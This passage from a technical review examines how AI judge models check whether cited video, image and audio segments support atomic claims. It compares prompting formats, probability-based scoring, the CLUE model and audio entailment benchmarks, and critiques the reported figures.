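A fact can also have several segments attached to it. Suppose an answer cites two clips for "the river rose two metres overnight". The first clip shows a gauge at three metres on Monday evening, and the second shows the same gauge at five metres on Tuesday morning. Only the two clips together establish the rise.

MuRGAt's judge would receive both clips together, so it could accept this fact. Martin and colleagues' automatic version compares the fact with one source at a time and keeps the highest score. If each clip scores 0.1, the result is 0.1 and the fact fails. They acknowledge that this method cannot assess conclusions drawn from several sources. Splitting the fact further wouldn't help, because "the gauge read three metres on Monday" and "the gauge read five metres on Tuesday" would both pass, but the rise is a separate fact that still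 needs both clips.

Keeping the highest score can also make the check too lenient. If a judge wrongly accepts an unsupported fact 5% of the time, and its errors on different videos are independent, it has about a 40% chance of accepting the fact on at least one of ten videos. Keeping only the highest score also hides conflicts between sources. If an early news clip reports three injured and a later one reports five, "three people were injured" passes because the first clip supports it. A judge given both clips together could at least detect the conflict.

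One reason to work with one video at a time is that several long videos may not fit in memory together. Another is that, according to Martin and colleagues, models lack training data with multiple videos. Some commercial models have looser limits. Google Cloud allows up to ten videos per prompt for these models, but that doesn't mean they reason well across them.

Martin and colleagues tried joint checking when they adapted ALCE, an older measure of text citations that requires it. Their program starts by sampling one frame per second from each video. If the videos don't fit in GPU memory, it halves the frame rate for all of them and tries again.

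Four ten-minute videos produce 2,400 frames at the starting rate. If the memory holds only 400, the program has to halve the rate three times, to 1,200, then 600, then 300 frames. The judge then receives one frame every eight seconds, so a one-second event has a 12.5% chance of appearing. A six-second clip cited alongside those videos would keep only one frame. The verdict on a fact can therefore change if the answer also cites a long video, or if someone runs the check on a smaller machine. The program allows up to ten halvings, which would leave one frame every 17 minutes, but it never reached that limit on the videos used.

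### Text in place of the recording

A checker can avoid frame rates and memory limits by replacing the recording with text, such as a transcript, a caption or an article that a person wrote about it. Text takes far less computing power to process, and every judge receives the same words. Text also stays available longer. Martin and colleagues could not use the VIOLIN dataset because its videos are no longer distributed. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello released the transcripts from their audit, but YouTube's terms kept them from releasing the videos.

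The drawback is that no text contains everything in a recording. A transcript leaves out the picture, tone of voice and background noise, and speech recognition makes mistakes. An article covers only what its author chose to mention, so a fact plainly visible in the video can fail the check because the article omits it. Martin and colleagues accept this when they assess an answer's overall quality, since an omitted fact may be irrelevant to the topic, but they count it as a limitation when they assess citations, where the only question is whether the source supports the fact.

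They compared the two kinds of evidence with human judgments using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Their scale runs from −100 (reversed rankings) to 100 (identical rankings).

| What the automatic judge checked facts against | Agreement with people who checked against the videos | Agreement with people who checked against the human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| The videos | 73.3 | −3.3 |
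| The human-written reference | −6.7 | 77.2 |

Each automatic check agreed well with people who used the same kind of evidence and not at all with people who used the other kind. The text version therefore reliably measures whether an answer matches what the reference covers, which is not what the video version measures. The comparison included only three versions of one system writing about ten topics, but it counts against using a reference article to grade citations to video. Martin and colleagues recommend the text version for quick checks and the videos for a full evaluation.

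A model that describes a video in text can introduce errors as well as leave things out. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn AI-generated instructional videos into lists of claims. One video about depositing a cheque with a phone showed two pictures of the front of the cheque, but Gemini described them as the front and the back. All 11 claims then passed, because Gemini had corrected the mistake that the check was supposed to find.

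### Rechecking claims with the picture

Two experiments tested what happens when a judge receives the picture as well as the text, and they point in opposite directions.

The first is the recheck in the YouTube audit. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello drew a balanced sample of 1,028 claims but lost 31 to technical errors. With the video added, Gemini 3 Flash judged 624 of the remaining 997 claims (62.6%) supported, up from about half. This figure doesn't describe Gemini's search as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included many unsupported claims in the sample. In the full audit, the same judge had flagged only 3.8% to 6.0% of claims using text alone.

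The net shift is about 125 claims, and some of it could be judge noise, meaning verdicts that would have changed on a second reading without any new evidence. This noise probably doesn't cancel out, even though the sample is balanced. Most claims in the full audit are supported, so even a low rate of false alarms puts many supported claims in the half judged unsupported. A second reading would tend to correct those verdicts, while few claims in the other half would change to unsupported.

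The audit's human labels give a rough estimate of how many claims in the recheck were wrongly flagged as unsupported. One annotator labelled 101 claims and disagreed with the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on five. The judge had flagged all 46 claims that this annotator considered unsupported, so all five disagreements were false alarms, or about one in ten of the claims it had flagged. At that rate, the unsupported half of the recheck would contain about 50 false alarms. The other annotator disagreed with the judge on 10 of 102 claims. If those were all false alarms too, the rate would be about one in five and the recheck would contain about 100.

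Noise could therefore explain between 50 and 100 of the 125 changes if the second reading cleared every false alarm. That estimate is probably too high. The main audit ran its judges at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so the judge might have made many of the same mistakes again. The judge also cited visual evidence in 16.0% of its decisions, or about 160 claims. That is enough to account for the whole shift, but Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello don't report how many of those 160 verdicts changed. Judging the same 997 claims a second time from text alone would have measured the noise directly. Whatever caused the shift, most of the unsupported claims stayed unsupported when the judge had the video.

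In the second experiment, adding the picture made the judge's scores agree less with people's choices. Wang and Chen extracted claims from videos by four video generators and had Gemini 3.1 Pro verify the claims alone, with a short clip from the relevant moment, or with the middle frame of that clip. The wording of the claims stayed the same. Human annotators compared pairs of videos made from the same prompt and chose the more factual one. Agreement measures how often the automatic score favoured the same video, with half a point for a tie, so guessing would give about 50%.

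| What the judge received | Agreement with people | Share of claims judged correct, by video generator |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text only | 70.4% | 63.2% to 83.2% |
| Text and one frame | 58.3% | 43.1% to 62.1% |
| Text and a clip of about 2–10 seconds | 58.3% | 48.9% to 69.9% |

Wang and Chen suggest that adding visual evidence removes some of the benefit of splitting an answer into atomic facts. A frame or clip shows objects, actions and details that the claim doesn't mention, which makes it harder for the judge to isolate the relevant evidence. Wang and Chen also note that visual evidence makes the test stricter, because the judge has to decide whether the visual content supports the claim as well as whether the claim is correct.

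The evidence for a real drop in agreement is weak. These four generators account for 54 of the human comparisons, so the gap between 70.4% and 58.3% amounts to 6.5 comparisons. Only one person judged each pair of videos, and the annotators had to choose a winner even when the two videos were equally good.

The experiment also differs from a citation check because its judge compares claims with general knowledge about the world. A model may be able to judge whether a particular phone has a SIM card tray without seeing any video, and an AI-generated video of such a tray is no evidence that the phone has one. In the YouTube audit, the video was the source and could supply a detail missing from the transcript, which helps explain why the picture led to more approvals in the audit and fewer in this experiment. A citation judge needs the cited segment, because a claim can be true even when its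 citation doesn't show it. If Wang and Chen are right about distracting details, though, that judge should receive the shortest segment that still contains the evidence.

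## How a judge model reaches a verdict

The judge takes a short fact and a segment of media and produces a verdict. Because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the verdict depends partly on what the checker prompts the model to write, and on how software converts that output into a label or a number. The table applies the main methods to one fact from the concert example, "The singer wears a pink shirt", and the frame at 0:06.

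| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | The fact and the frame | "Yes" |
| Reasoning first | The same, plus an instruction to reason | A few sentences about the shirt, then "Yes" |
| Structured form | The same, plus a form to fill in | A field of reasons, then a field with the verdict |
| Token probabilities | The fact and the frame | The probability of "True" relative to "False", such as 0.8 |
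| Marked regions | The fact, the frame and a box around the shirt | A score such as 0.8, then an explanation |
| Tree of sub-claims | A longer statement and written observations about the media | A score for each part and one for the whole |
| Confidence tokens | The fact and the frame | Probabilities for 100 levels of confidence, averaged into one number |

### Yes or no, with or without reasons

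The simplest prompt calls for a one-word answer. In one prompt, Martin and colleagues ask the judge whether the videos fully support a sentence and tell it to put "yes" or "no" between two tags, so that a program can find the answer. If the judge writes something else, the program has no valid verdict to record.

Other prompts ask the judge to reason before it answers. The model writes from beginning to end, so its reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. A structured form enforces this order by placing the reasons field above the verdict field.

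Wan and colleagues compared these three formats on 917 human-labelled cases. Each case pairs an atomic fact with either one or all of its cited segments, and the judge decides whether that evidence supports the fact. The table gives F1 scores.

| Judge | Plain question | Reasoning first | Structured form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.9 | 70.3 | 71.7 |
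| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 |

Reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by up to 3.3 points, but both Flash models scored highest with the plain question. This may be because many of these verdicts depend on seeing or hearing a detail, and a judge that missed the detail can't recover it through reasoning.

The best two results are effectively tied. With 917 cases, chance could move a score near 73 by about three points in either direction, and by more if the judge tends to get facts from the same answer right or wrong together. Wan and colleagues therefore chose the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash with the plain question as their standard judge. Gemini 3 Flash scored about five to eight points lower in every format, even though it is a newer model.

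The open Qwen3-Omni models did much worse, with best scores of 57.8 for the standard version and 58.7 for the version trained to reason. Wan and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on this step because it could not take video and audio streams directly.

An F1 of about 73 is hard to reconcile with the spot check described earlier, in which the researchers agreed with 47 of 50 automatic verdicts. F1 and agreement are different measures, and agreement can be high when most verdicts are the same and easy to confirm. But the 917 cases are better evidence, because there are far more of them and the annotators labelled them as part of a separate study of the models' answers.

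Checks on image captions work in a similar way. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) used a multimodal judge to measure how many of a caption's atomic claims were supported by the image and a detailed description written by a person. Some of the captions came from CapMAS, a system that checks its own claims against the image and rewrites the caption to keep the verified ones. On average, 7.0 of the 29.3 claims in each finished CapMAS caption still failed. CapMAS may have added some of these errors while rewriting, but the result suggests that a claim can pass one automatic check and fail another.

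### Using the probabilities behind the answer

A one-word answer does not show how close the decision was. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. A checker can ask the model to answer "True" or "False" and use the probability it assigned to each word as the first token of its answer.

Suppose the probability is 0.60 for "True" and 0.15 for "False", with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words. The score is the share that "True" has of the two:

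0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80

Software often works with logarithms instead. The difference ln 0.60 − ln 0.15 is about 1.39, and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns this back into 0.80.

A score lets the checker choose how strict to be, for example by accepting only facts above 0.9. It also avoids the randomness of sampling a verdict. Martin and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0.7, where a model picks its words partly at random. A judge that gives "yes" and "no" nearly equal probabilities can then change its verdict between runs, even though those probabilities stay the same.

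The score also doesn't show how likely the model was to answer "True" or "False" at all. Probabilities of 0.020 and 0.005 would give 0.80 too, although the model was very unlikely to use either word. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the judge is right 80% of the time unless someone has checked that it is calibrated. The method also works poorly when the judge reasons before answering. Its first token is then the start of the reasoning, and by the time it writes "True" or "False", the reasoning has usually determined the answer.

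### Tying the verdict to part of the image

A score still does not show which part of an image led to it. *VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) describes a judge that links each verdict on a still image to marked regions. The system splits a caption into claims, and a separate object-finding model draws boxes around the regions relevant to each one. The judge receives the claim, the whole image and the boxes. Software converts the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a score with the sigmoid calculation above, and the caption's score is the average over all its claims.

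The judge writes its explanation after the scores are fixed, so the explanation can't change them. In the reasons-first form, the written reasons come before the verdict and are meant to affect it.

A judge could ignore the boxes, so Roy and colleagues trained theirs to depend on them. An earlier stage of training used pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as "two dogs" and "three dogs", with the image unchanged. The final stage then compared the marked region E with a random region R of the same image I. Writing s for the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", the training encouraged two results for a supported claim:

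- s(image with E covered) < s(image with R covered)
- s(only E visible) > s(only R visible)

In the pink shirt example, covering the shirt should lower the score more than covering a patch of wall, and the shirt alone should support the claim better than the wall alone.

Roy and colleagues tested the judge on 8,735 claims about 600 images. People had rated each claim from 0 (contradicted or not supported) to 4 (fully supported). The figures below are rank correlations with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

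| Judge | Agreement with people on single claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.7 |
| VisExMEM, 9 billion parameters | 44.9 |
| VQAScore, an older measure based on answer probabilities | 42.0 |
| VisExMEM, 4 billion parameters | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters, without the training | 36.5 |

The training and the boxes together raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score by 8.4 points. But VQAScore came within three points of the improved model without marking any regions, so the boxes help more with inspecting a verdict than with making it accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead, although it may have had a small advantage because it had also split the texts into the claims being judged.

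Annotators rated VisExMEM's explanations almost as useful as GPT-5.6 Sol's, at 4.75 and 4.85 out of 5, despite the large gap between the two models in the table. A useful explanation is therefore weak evidence that the score it explains is right. VisExMEM has the practical advantages of running locally and being faster, at 8.9 seconds per image compared with about 30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Boxes suit some facts better than others. A claim that there is no dog in the picture has no region to mark, and a claim about an event in a video would need a time as well as a place.

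### Scoring a tree of sub-claims

Some statements need a verdict on the whole as well as on each part. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) splits a statement into smaller claims, splits those again where possible, and scores the smallest claims, called leaves. For example, "The hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba, and Haiti" becomes three claims, one for each place.

The judge in this system works from text produced by other models and does not receive the media directly. Those models write observations about frames or photographs and transcribe speech, and a search then selects the observations most relevant to each leaf, typically three to ten. The judge gives an initial score from 0 to 100 based on a general summary of the material, then adjusts it as it receives each observation. It also writes an explanation, so a person can see which part of a statement failed and correct it.

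If claims A and B together make up statement H, the system can calculate the probability of H as

P(H) = P(A | B) × P(B)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. This matters when the parts depend on each other. Suppose B is "the speaker is the mayor" and A is "the mayor orders an evacuation". If the judge gives B 0.6 and is 90% sure of A once B is settled, the whole statement gets 0.54. If it had scored A at 0.6 without assuming B, simply multiplying the two would give 0.36.

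Multiplication gives longer statements lower scores. With every factor at 0.9, a statement with three leaves gets 0.73 and one with ten gets 0.35. Sanders and Van Durme therefore average the leaves when they compare possible answers, but an average can obscure a single low-scoring leaf. Three leaves at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.73, although the statement contains a claim that is almost certainly wrong.

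The alternative is to give all the leaves and scores to another language model, which picks the answer. On TVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about television clips, this raised accuracy from 65.5% to 68.8%. It also makes the verdict less transparent, because the last step is again an unexplained judgment by a model. The test measures whether the system chooses the right answer, which is easier than deciding whether a particular segment supports one claim, because the right answer only has to score higher than the other options.

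The evidence for scoring single claims is better. On 3,600 ambiguous images, the adjusted scores were closer to people's probability judgments than scores from plainer prompts or from a classifier trained for the task. But the method has the same limits as any check that replaces the media with text.

### CLUE, a judge trained to give probabilities

A judge can also learn to produce probabilities directly. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in which a model estimates the probability that a claim is true given text, audio, video or a combination. For testing, four annotators estimated these probabilities for 2,526 pairs of videos and claims about ten events, including the Notre-Dame fire and Hurricane Irma. Zhang and colleagues then trained CLUE, a small model with 3 billion parameters, for the task.

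#### Training labels

Probabilities assigned by people are expensive to collect, so most of CLUE's training labels for sound and video came from a larger "teacher" model. The teacher judged each claim five times, and the scores were averaged to limit the effect of outliers. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.85 give a label of 0.75.

On a small set of claims that all the annotators had labelled, averaging raised the strongest teacher's accuracy from 65.7% to 85.7%. Zhang and colleagues also report that its mean squared error, the average squared gap from the human probabilities, fell to 0.0000156. This error is hard to believe and less credible than the rise in accuracy. It would put the teacher typically within half a percentage point of the human probabilities, yet the teacher was still on the wrong side of 50% for one claim in seven.

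#### From 100 tokens to one number

CLUE does not write "0.75" as text. Zhang and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model produces a probability for each token, and its verdict is the weighted sum

p̂ = Σ f(bᵢ) × p(tokenᵢ)

where f(bᵢ) is the value that bin i stands for. With three bins instead of 100, the calculation might look like this:

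| Bin | Value of the bin | Probability of its token | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| **Sum** | | **1.0** | **0.74** |

Choosing the most likely bin would give 0.9 and ignore the probability the model put on the other bins. The sum includes that probability, but it can't distinguish an even split between "low" and "high" from all the probability on "middle", because both give 0.5.

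In training, the target is a narrow bell curve centred on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a label of 0.75, about 95% of the target lies between 0.65 and 0.85. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities P are from the target Q:

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ × log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The curve penalizes the model only slightly for answering 0.74 when the target is 0.75, but heavily for answering 0.10. A single-token target would penalize both answers equally.

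#### Results by modality

The table compares CLUE with the best of the other models, which were not trained on this mix of media. For accuracy, a probability above 0.5 counts as "supported". The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Evidence | CLUE, accuracy | Best other model, accuracy | CLUE, error | Best other model, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | – | 5.7 | 7.5 |
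| Short sound recordings (Clotho) | 95.8% | 74.3% | – | – |
| Picture from news and event videos | 74.6% | 81.1% | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Sound from those videos | 70.2% | 66.8% | 8.4 | 14.3 |
| Picture and sound | 70.1% | 54.0% | 7.9 | 15.2 |

CLUE had lower errors than the other models throughout, which is impressive for its size. But Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion parameters, was more accurate on the picture, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that CLUE beats every other method in every modality. An error of 7.8 also still corresponds to a typical gap of about 28 percentage points from the human judgment, so a single CLUE probability is only a rough estimate.

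The result for short recordings also needs some caution, because CLUE had trained on other recordings from the same collection. Sound from the event videos was much harder.

The weighted sum helped most where the picture was involved. A version of CLUE that wrote its probability as ordinary text reached only 56.3% on the picture and 54.3% on picture and sound. On sound alone, it did slightly better than the weighted sum, reaching 71.5% with an error of only 3.4.

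#### Changing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues also ran a claim-only control, giving CLUE the claim without any media. Accuracy on the picture claims fell from 74.6% to 46.5%, so CLUE's verdicts depend on the video and are not guessed mainly from the wording.

The method also seems sensitive to other settings. Using 10 or 200 bins, or a wider or narrower bell curve, lowered accuracy by two to five points on the picture alone and by 11 to 14 points on picture and sound together. Because every alternative caused such a large drop, the 70.1% looks less reliable than the other results.

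The mix of training examples mattered even more. Trained on equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, CLUE reached 70.1% accuracy on picture and sound. Training on all the available data, which had 6.5 unsupported claims for each supported one, shifted its scores towards zero and reduced accuracy to 43.8%.

The training also had uneven results on another model family. A 5-billion-parameter version of CLUE built on Google's Gemma 4 scored 70.5% on the picture but only 53.6% on sound. A larger Gemma 4 model without the training scored 66.8% on sound.

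### Comparing judges across media

Martin and colleagues compared CLUE with other judges when choosing one for their MiRAGE framework. All figures are accuracy percentages.

| Judge | Parameters | Text | Audio | Video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7 billion | 50.9 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7 billion | 50.9 | 77.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 64.0 | – | 22.1 | – |
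| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 60.1 | – | 76.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 73.3 | – | 79.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7 billion | 65.3 | 81.9 | 50.5 | 45.2 |
| CLUE | 3 billion | 63.9 | 89.8 | 74.6 | 70.1 |

The larger Qwen3.5 was the best judge on text and video but cannot process sound, while CLUE was best on audio and on video with sound. A checker could therefore choose a judge for each fact based on the evidence cited, but a fact that needs both picture and sound would still go to a judge that is right only 70% of the time. Martin and colleagues describe automatic verification as the bottleneck in their framework.

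The comparison isn't independent, because several people worked on both CLUE and MiRAGE. Some of the text labels also came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the text column partly measures agreement with a model rather than with people.

The other models' audio scores differ between the two papers, although both papers use Clotho and sound from the event videos. Zhang and colleagues give Qwen2-Audio 48.7% on Clotho and 34.7% on the event-video sound. Martin and colleagues report 77.9%, which is too high to be an average of those two scores. CLUE's 89.8% does lie between its two scores in the earlier table. Different prompts or recordings may explain the discrepancy, but CLUE's lead on audio looks much larger in one paper than in the other.

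These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 judge video. The newest judge in the tests above is GPT-5.6 Sol, and Roy and colleagues used it only on still images. The newest judges in the video tests are Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

### Why one judge scored 22.1%

Qwen2.5-VL's score of 22.1% on video is strange. Martin and colleagues describe the labels as evenly split between supported and unsupported claims, so guessing or always giving the same answer would score about 50%. A score of 22.1% would mean that the judge was wrong far more often than chance would explain, and reversing its answers would give 77.9%, close to the best result in the column.

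Video understanding does not seem to be the problem. When Zhang and colleagues had the model output probabilities, its error was 13.3, slightly better than Qwen2.5-Omni's 14.1. A single failed run is also an unlikely explanation, since a second set of yes-or-no results gave 24.0%. However, the reporting contains at least one mistake, because both papers give the same 22.1%, but Zhang and colleagues list the model with 32 billion parameters and Martin and colleagues list it with 7 billion.

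The likeliest explanation is that the test isn't balanced. The papers give identical scores on video with sound for both of the models they share, so they almost certainly used the same claims. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 on those claims for several versions of CLUE, which is enough to estimate how many are supported. If T is the share of claims that a judge correctly accepts and E is the share that it gets wrong, then

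F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

One version had an accuracy of 79.4% and an F1 of 0.877. It therefore misjudged 20.6% of the claims and correctly accepted about 73% of them as supported, so at least 73% of the claims must be supported. Another had an accuracy of 43.8% and an F1 of 0.472, so it misjudged 56.2% of the claims and correctly accepted about 25%. Even if all its errors were supported claims that it rejected, no more than 81% of the claims could be supported.

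A judge that always answered "no" would therefore score between 19% and 27% on these claims. The picture-only claims probably have a similar mix, because CLUE's accuracy on them falls steadily as the acceptance threshold rises, as it would if most of them were supported. If so, Qwen2.5-VL's score of 22.1% suggests that it answered "no" to almost everything. Invalid outputs could have had the same effect if the software counted them as "no" or as errors. Counting the model's "yes", "no" and invalid answers would show which happened.

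The imbalance also affects the better scores. A judge that accepted every claim about video with sound would be right at least 73% of the time, compared with 70.1% for CLUE. The squared errors are stronger evidence that CLUE works. The annotators mostly chose probabilities near 0 or 100%, so giving every claim the same probability would produce an error of roughly 15 to 20, compared with CLUE's 7.9. The imbalance may also help explain why CLUE fell to 46.5% when it was given only the claims, because a judge without evidence should withhold support even from true claims.

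## Checking claims against sound

Suppose an answer cites ten seconds of a phone recording from a bus stop, in which a woman says "The bus is late again" over a steady hiss. The answer claims that someone said the bus was late, that the speaker was Amina, and that it was raining.

| Claim | Evidence in the recording | Evidence in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Someone says that the bus is late | The words | The words, if the software recognised them correctly |
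| Amina says that the bus is late | A voice, but no name | None, unless the transcript names the speakers |
| It is raining | An ambiguous hiss | None |

The words are enough to check the first claim. The second normally needs evidence beyond the voice itself, such as a companion calling her Amina or another recording of her to compare. The third depends on the hiss, which could be rain, tyres on a wet road or food frying at a nearby stall.

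Sounds in a recording are also hard to separate. Objects in a photograph mostly occupy separate areas, so a checker can draw a box around one, but a recording combines the voice and the hiss in a single signal. That signal may carry words, a speaker's identity, tone of voice, music and background events, and a judge may handle some of these better than others. CLUE, for instance, did far better on short sound recordings than on the sound of news and event videos.

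### Audio Entailment

Deshmukh and colleagues built their Audio Entailment test from written descriptions of recordings in two collections, Clotho and AudioCaps. Each test recording had five descriptions written by people. GPT-4 used the descriptions to generate statements that should be supported, neutral or contradicted. Annotators accepted or rejected each statement, and when they rejected one, they listened to the recording and wrote a replacement. The test sets contain 3,135 statements about Clotho recordings and 14,355 about AudioCaps recordings.

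In one recording, many people talk at once in a public place before a man shouts. The supported statement describes a noisy indoor space with several conversations and an occasional shout. The neutral one puts the crowd in a café where a barista announces an order, and the contradicted one describes a quiet library.

The descriptions are an imperfect substitute for the sound. The people who described the AudioCaps recordings could also watch the video, so a "supported" statement may depend on something they saw. Some of the contradicted statements are easy to reject because they describe a completely different scene, such as a choir in a concert hall for a recording of birdsong and footsteps, while a false claim in a real answer may get only one detail wrong.

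Deshmukh and colleagues tested generative and contrastive models. The generative models wrote a reply, and another language model assigned it one of the three labels. Contrastive models, such as those in the CLAP family, convert the recording and the statement into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. The researchers counted high similarity as support, middling similarity as neutral and low similarity as contradiction. The table shows accuracy on Clotho, where random guessing would score about 33%.

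| Model | All statements | Supported | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 54.4% | 90.2% | 15.7% | 57.3% |
| SALMONN | 52.2% | 67.8% | 7.1% | 81.8% |
| MS CLAP 2023 | 51.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 73.0% |
| GAMA | 48.3% | 81.4% | 41.2% | 22.1% |

The best result on AudioCaps was 58.7%, from another contrastive model, LAION-CLAP. Some verdicts were also unstable. Replacing "it" with "the" in the prompt could make SALMONN or GAMA accept a statement it had rejected.

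Describing the recording before judging the statement raised Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy from 54.4% to 60.8% and its F1 from 49.8 to 56.0. Without this step, the model had tended to agree with the statement, and the description helped it detect contradictions. The same step raised accuracy from 83.3% to 86.4% for a classifier trained on MS CLAP 2023 features.

#### Later scores

These zero-shot scores, from models not trained on the task, are now out of date. Deshmukh, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Mellow*, reported that their small model of the same name reached 91.2% on Clotho and 89.7% on AudioCaps. Masztalski, Grzeszczyk and Sikorski (2026), in *Samsone*, raised these scores to 93.4% and 93.7% with a 134-million-parameter model, small enough to run on a phone.

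Both models, however, had trained on data that included 11,511 statements from the Clotho part of Audio Entailment, so it is fairer to compare them with the trained classifier, which scored 86.4%. Mellow scored lowest on neutral statements about AudioCaps recordings, at 73.5%, compared with 99.7% on contradicted ones.

A model can also score high on this test without understanding audio well in general. An early version of Mellow, built on the old language model GPT-2, scored 93.5% on the Clotho statements but 40.0% on MMAU, a broad multiple-choice test of audio understanding where guessing scores about 26%. The finished model scored higher on MMAU, at 48.4%, but slightly lower on Audio Entailment.

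Training may have taught these models how GPT-4 tends to word a neutral or contradicted statement. Testing them on Audio Entailment with the claims but no audio would measure this. The closest evidence comes from MMAU, where Mellow's accuracy fell by only about 13 points and stayed above chance when random noise replaced the audio. Masztalski and colleagues found another possible shortcut in the shared training data, where the second option was the right answer to most of the multiple-choice questions, so they shuffled the options when training Samsone.

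### Accented speech and very short recordings

Audio Entailment is mostly about events and scenes. *Afrispeech Semantics* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) extends the approach to African-accented speech, including general and medical speech, conversations, short recordings of names and commands, and Nigerian doctor–patient consultations. A language model wrote statements from the transcripts. Two annotators listened to each recording in full and corrected the statements, and a third settled disagreements. The tests cover entailment and related questions, such as whether an accent leads a model to add unsupported meaning.

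Qwen2-Audio did best on the main collection, AfriSpeech-200, labelling 71.3% of the statements correctly. Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 98% of the supported statements and 89% of the contradicted ones, but only 4% of the neutral ones. Kimi-Audio recognised 7% of the neutral statements. Both models would therefore label almost every claim that the recording neither supported nor contradicted as one or the other.

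The contrastive models did little better than guessing on the same collection, with F1 scores between 23 and 34. They had been competitive on Audio Entailment, which suggests that matching a recording to a description works better for sounds such as birdsong or footsteps than for the meaning of a spoken sentence.

Okocha and Grant also tested which claims models accept when a recording provides little evidence. In one example, a speaker reports that a census projects a population surge influenced by immigration. This supports "The population is projected to increase", but not "The census was designed to justify housing reforms".

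| Model | Unsupported statements accepted | Supported statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GAMA | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 39.2% | 97.5% |
| SALMONN | 27.2% | 35.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 17.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.3% | 62.5% |

GAMA accepted nearly every statement, so its acceptance is almost no evidence that the recording supports a statement. Qwen2.5-Omni rejected nearly all the unsupported statements, but also more than a third of the supported ones. For some of these models, the figures in the paper's discussion differ from those in its table, so the table is better evidence of how widely the models vary than of their exact order.

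A related test used statements meant to elicit guesses about the speaker or setting based on accent. For a recording about endangered species, one statement was that the researchers probably worked at a prestigious Western university. Qwen2-Audio accepted 33.3% of these statements and Audio Flamingo 2 accepted 96.8%. SALMONN accepted only 1.5%, but it also rejected nearly all the valid statements in this test. The acceptance rate doesn't isolate the effect of accent, because a model might accept the same statement given only a transcript. Testing the same words in several accents would show whether accent affects the rate.

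### Transcribing first or judging the recording

A checker can transcribe speech and give the transcript to an ordinary language model, or give the recording to a model that accepts audio. Okocha and Grant compared these two methods on medical speech. In the table, Whisper and Granite are speech-recognition systems, and the F1 scores run from 0 to 100.

| Route | System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
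| Transcript | Whisper, then Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9% | 73.7 |
| Transcript | Granite, then Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 71.5 |
| Transcript | Whisper, then Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0% | 53.6 |
| Transcript | Whisper, then Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 42.0 |
| Recording | Kimi-Audio | 65.0% | 60.0 |
| Recording | Qwen2-Audio | 55.2% | 55.3 |
| Recording | Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.9% | 52.7 |
| Recording | Audio Flamingo 3 | 62.2% | 51.6 |

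The most informative comparison is between Qwen2.5-Omni and Whisper paired with Qwen2.5-7B, because both use versions of the same language model. Transcribing first was 19 points more accurate. But when Mistral 7B read Whisper's transcripts, F1 was lower than for any of the four audio models in the table. Changing the language model made a much larger difference than changing the speech-recognition system.

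The systems don't seem to have judged the same statements. The published percentages are consistent with 207 statements for the transcript systems, 193 for most of the audio models and 120 for Kimi-Audio. The test also favours transcripts, because a language model wrote the statements from transcripts and most of them are about words. Even so, the best system correctly labelled only 54% of the contradicted statements.

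Having models describe the recording first had helped on Audio Entailment, but on the medical recordings it lowered F1 for four of the five models tested, with Qwen2-Audio's falling from 55.3 to 30.4. The instructions probably explain much of this, because they limited the description to one or two sentences and allowed the model to use only that description as evidence. Two sentences may be enough to describe ten seconds of footsteps, but they leave out most of a medical consultation. In the Audio Entailment experiment, Qwen-Audio-Chat could also use the recording itself.

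#### What each route misses

A transcription error can change "Amina" to "Aminu", and the judge may then reject a correct claim about who was mentioned. An error can also change "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty" and make a dangerous mistake look supported. Unfamiliar names are a particular risk in accented speech. Okocha and Grant found human checking especially valuable with accented speech, because the automatically written statements often departed from the original meaning.

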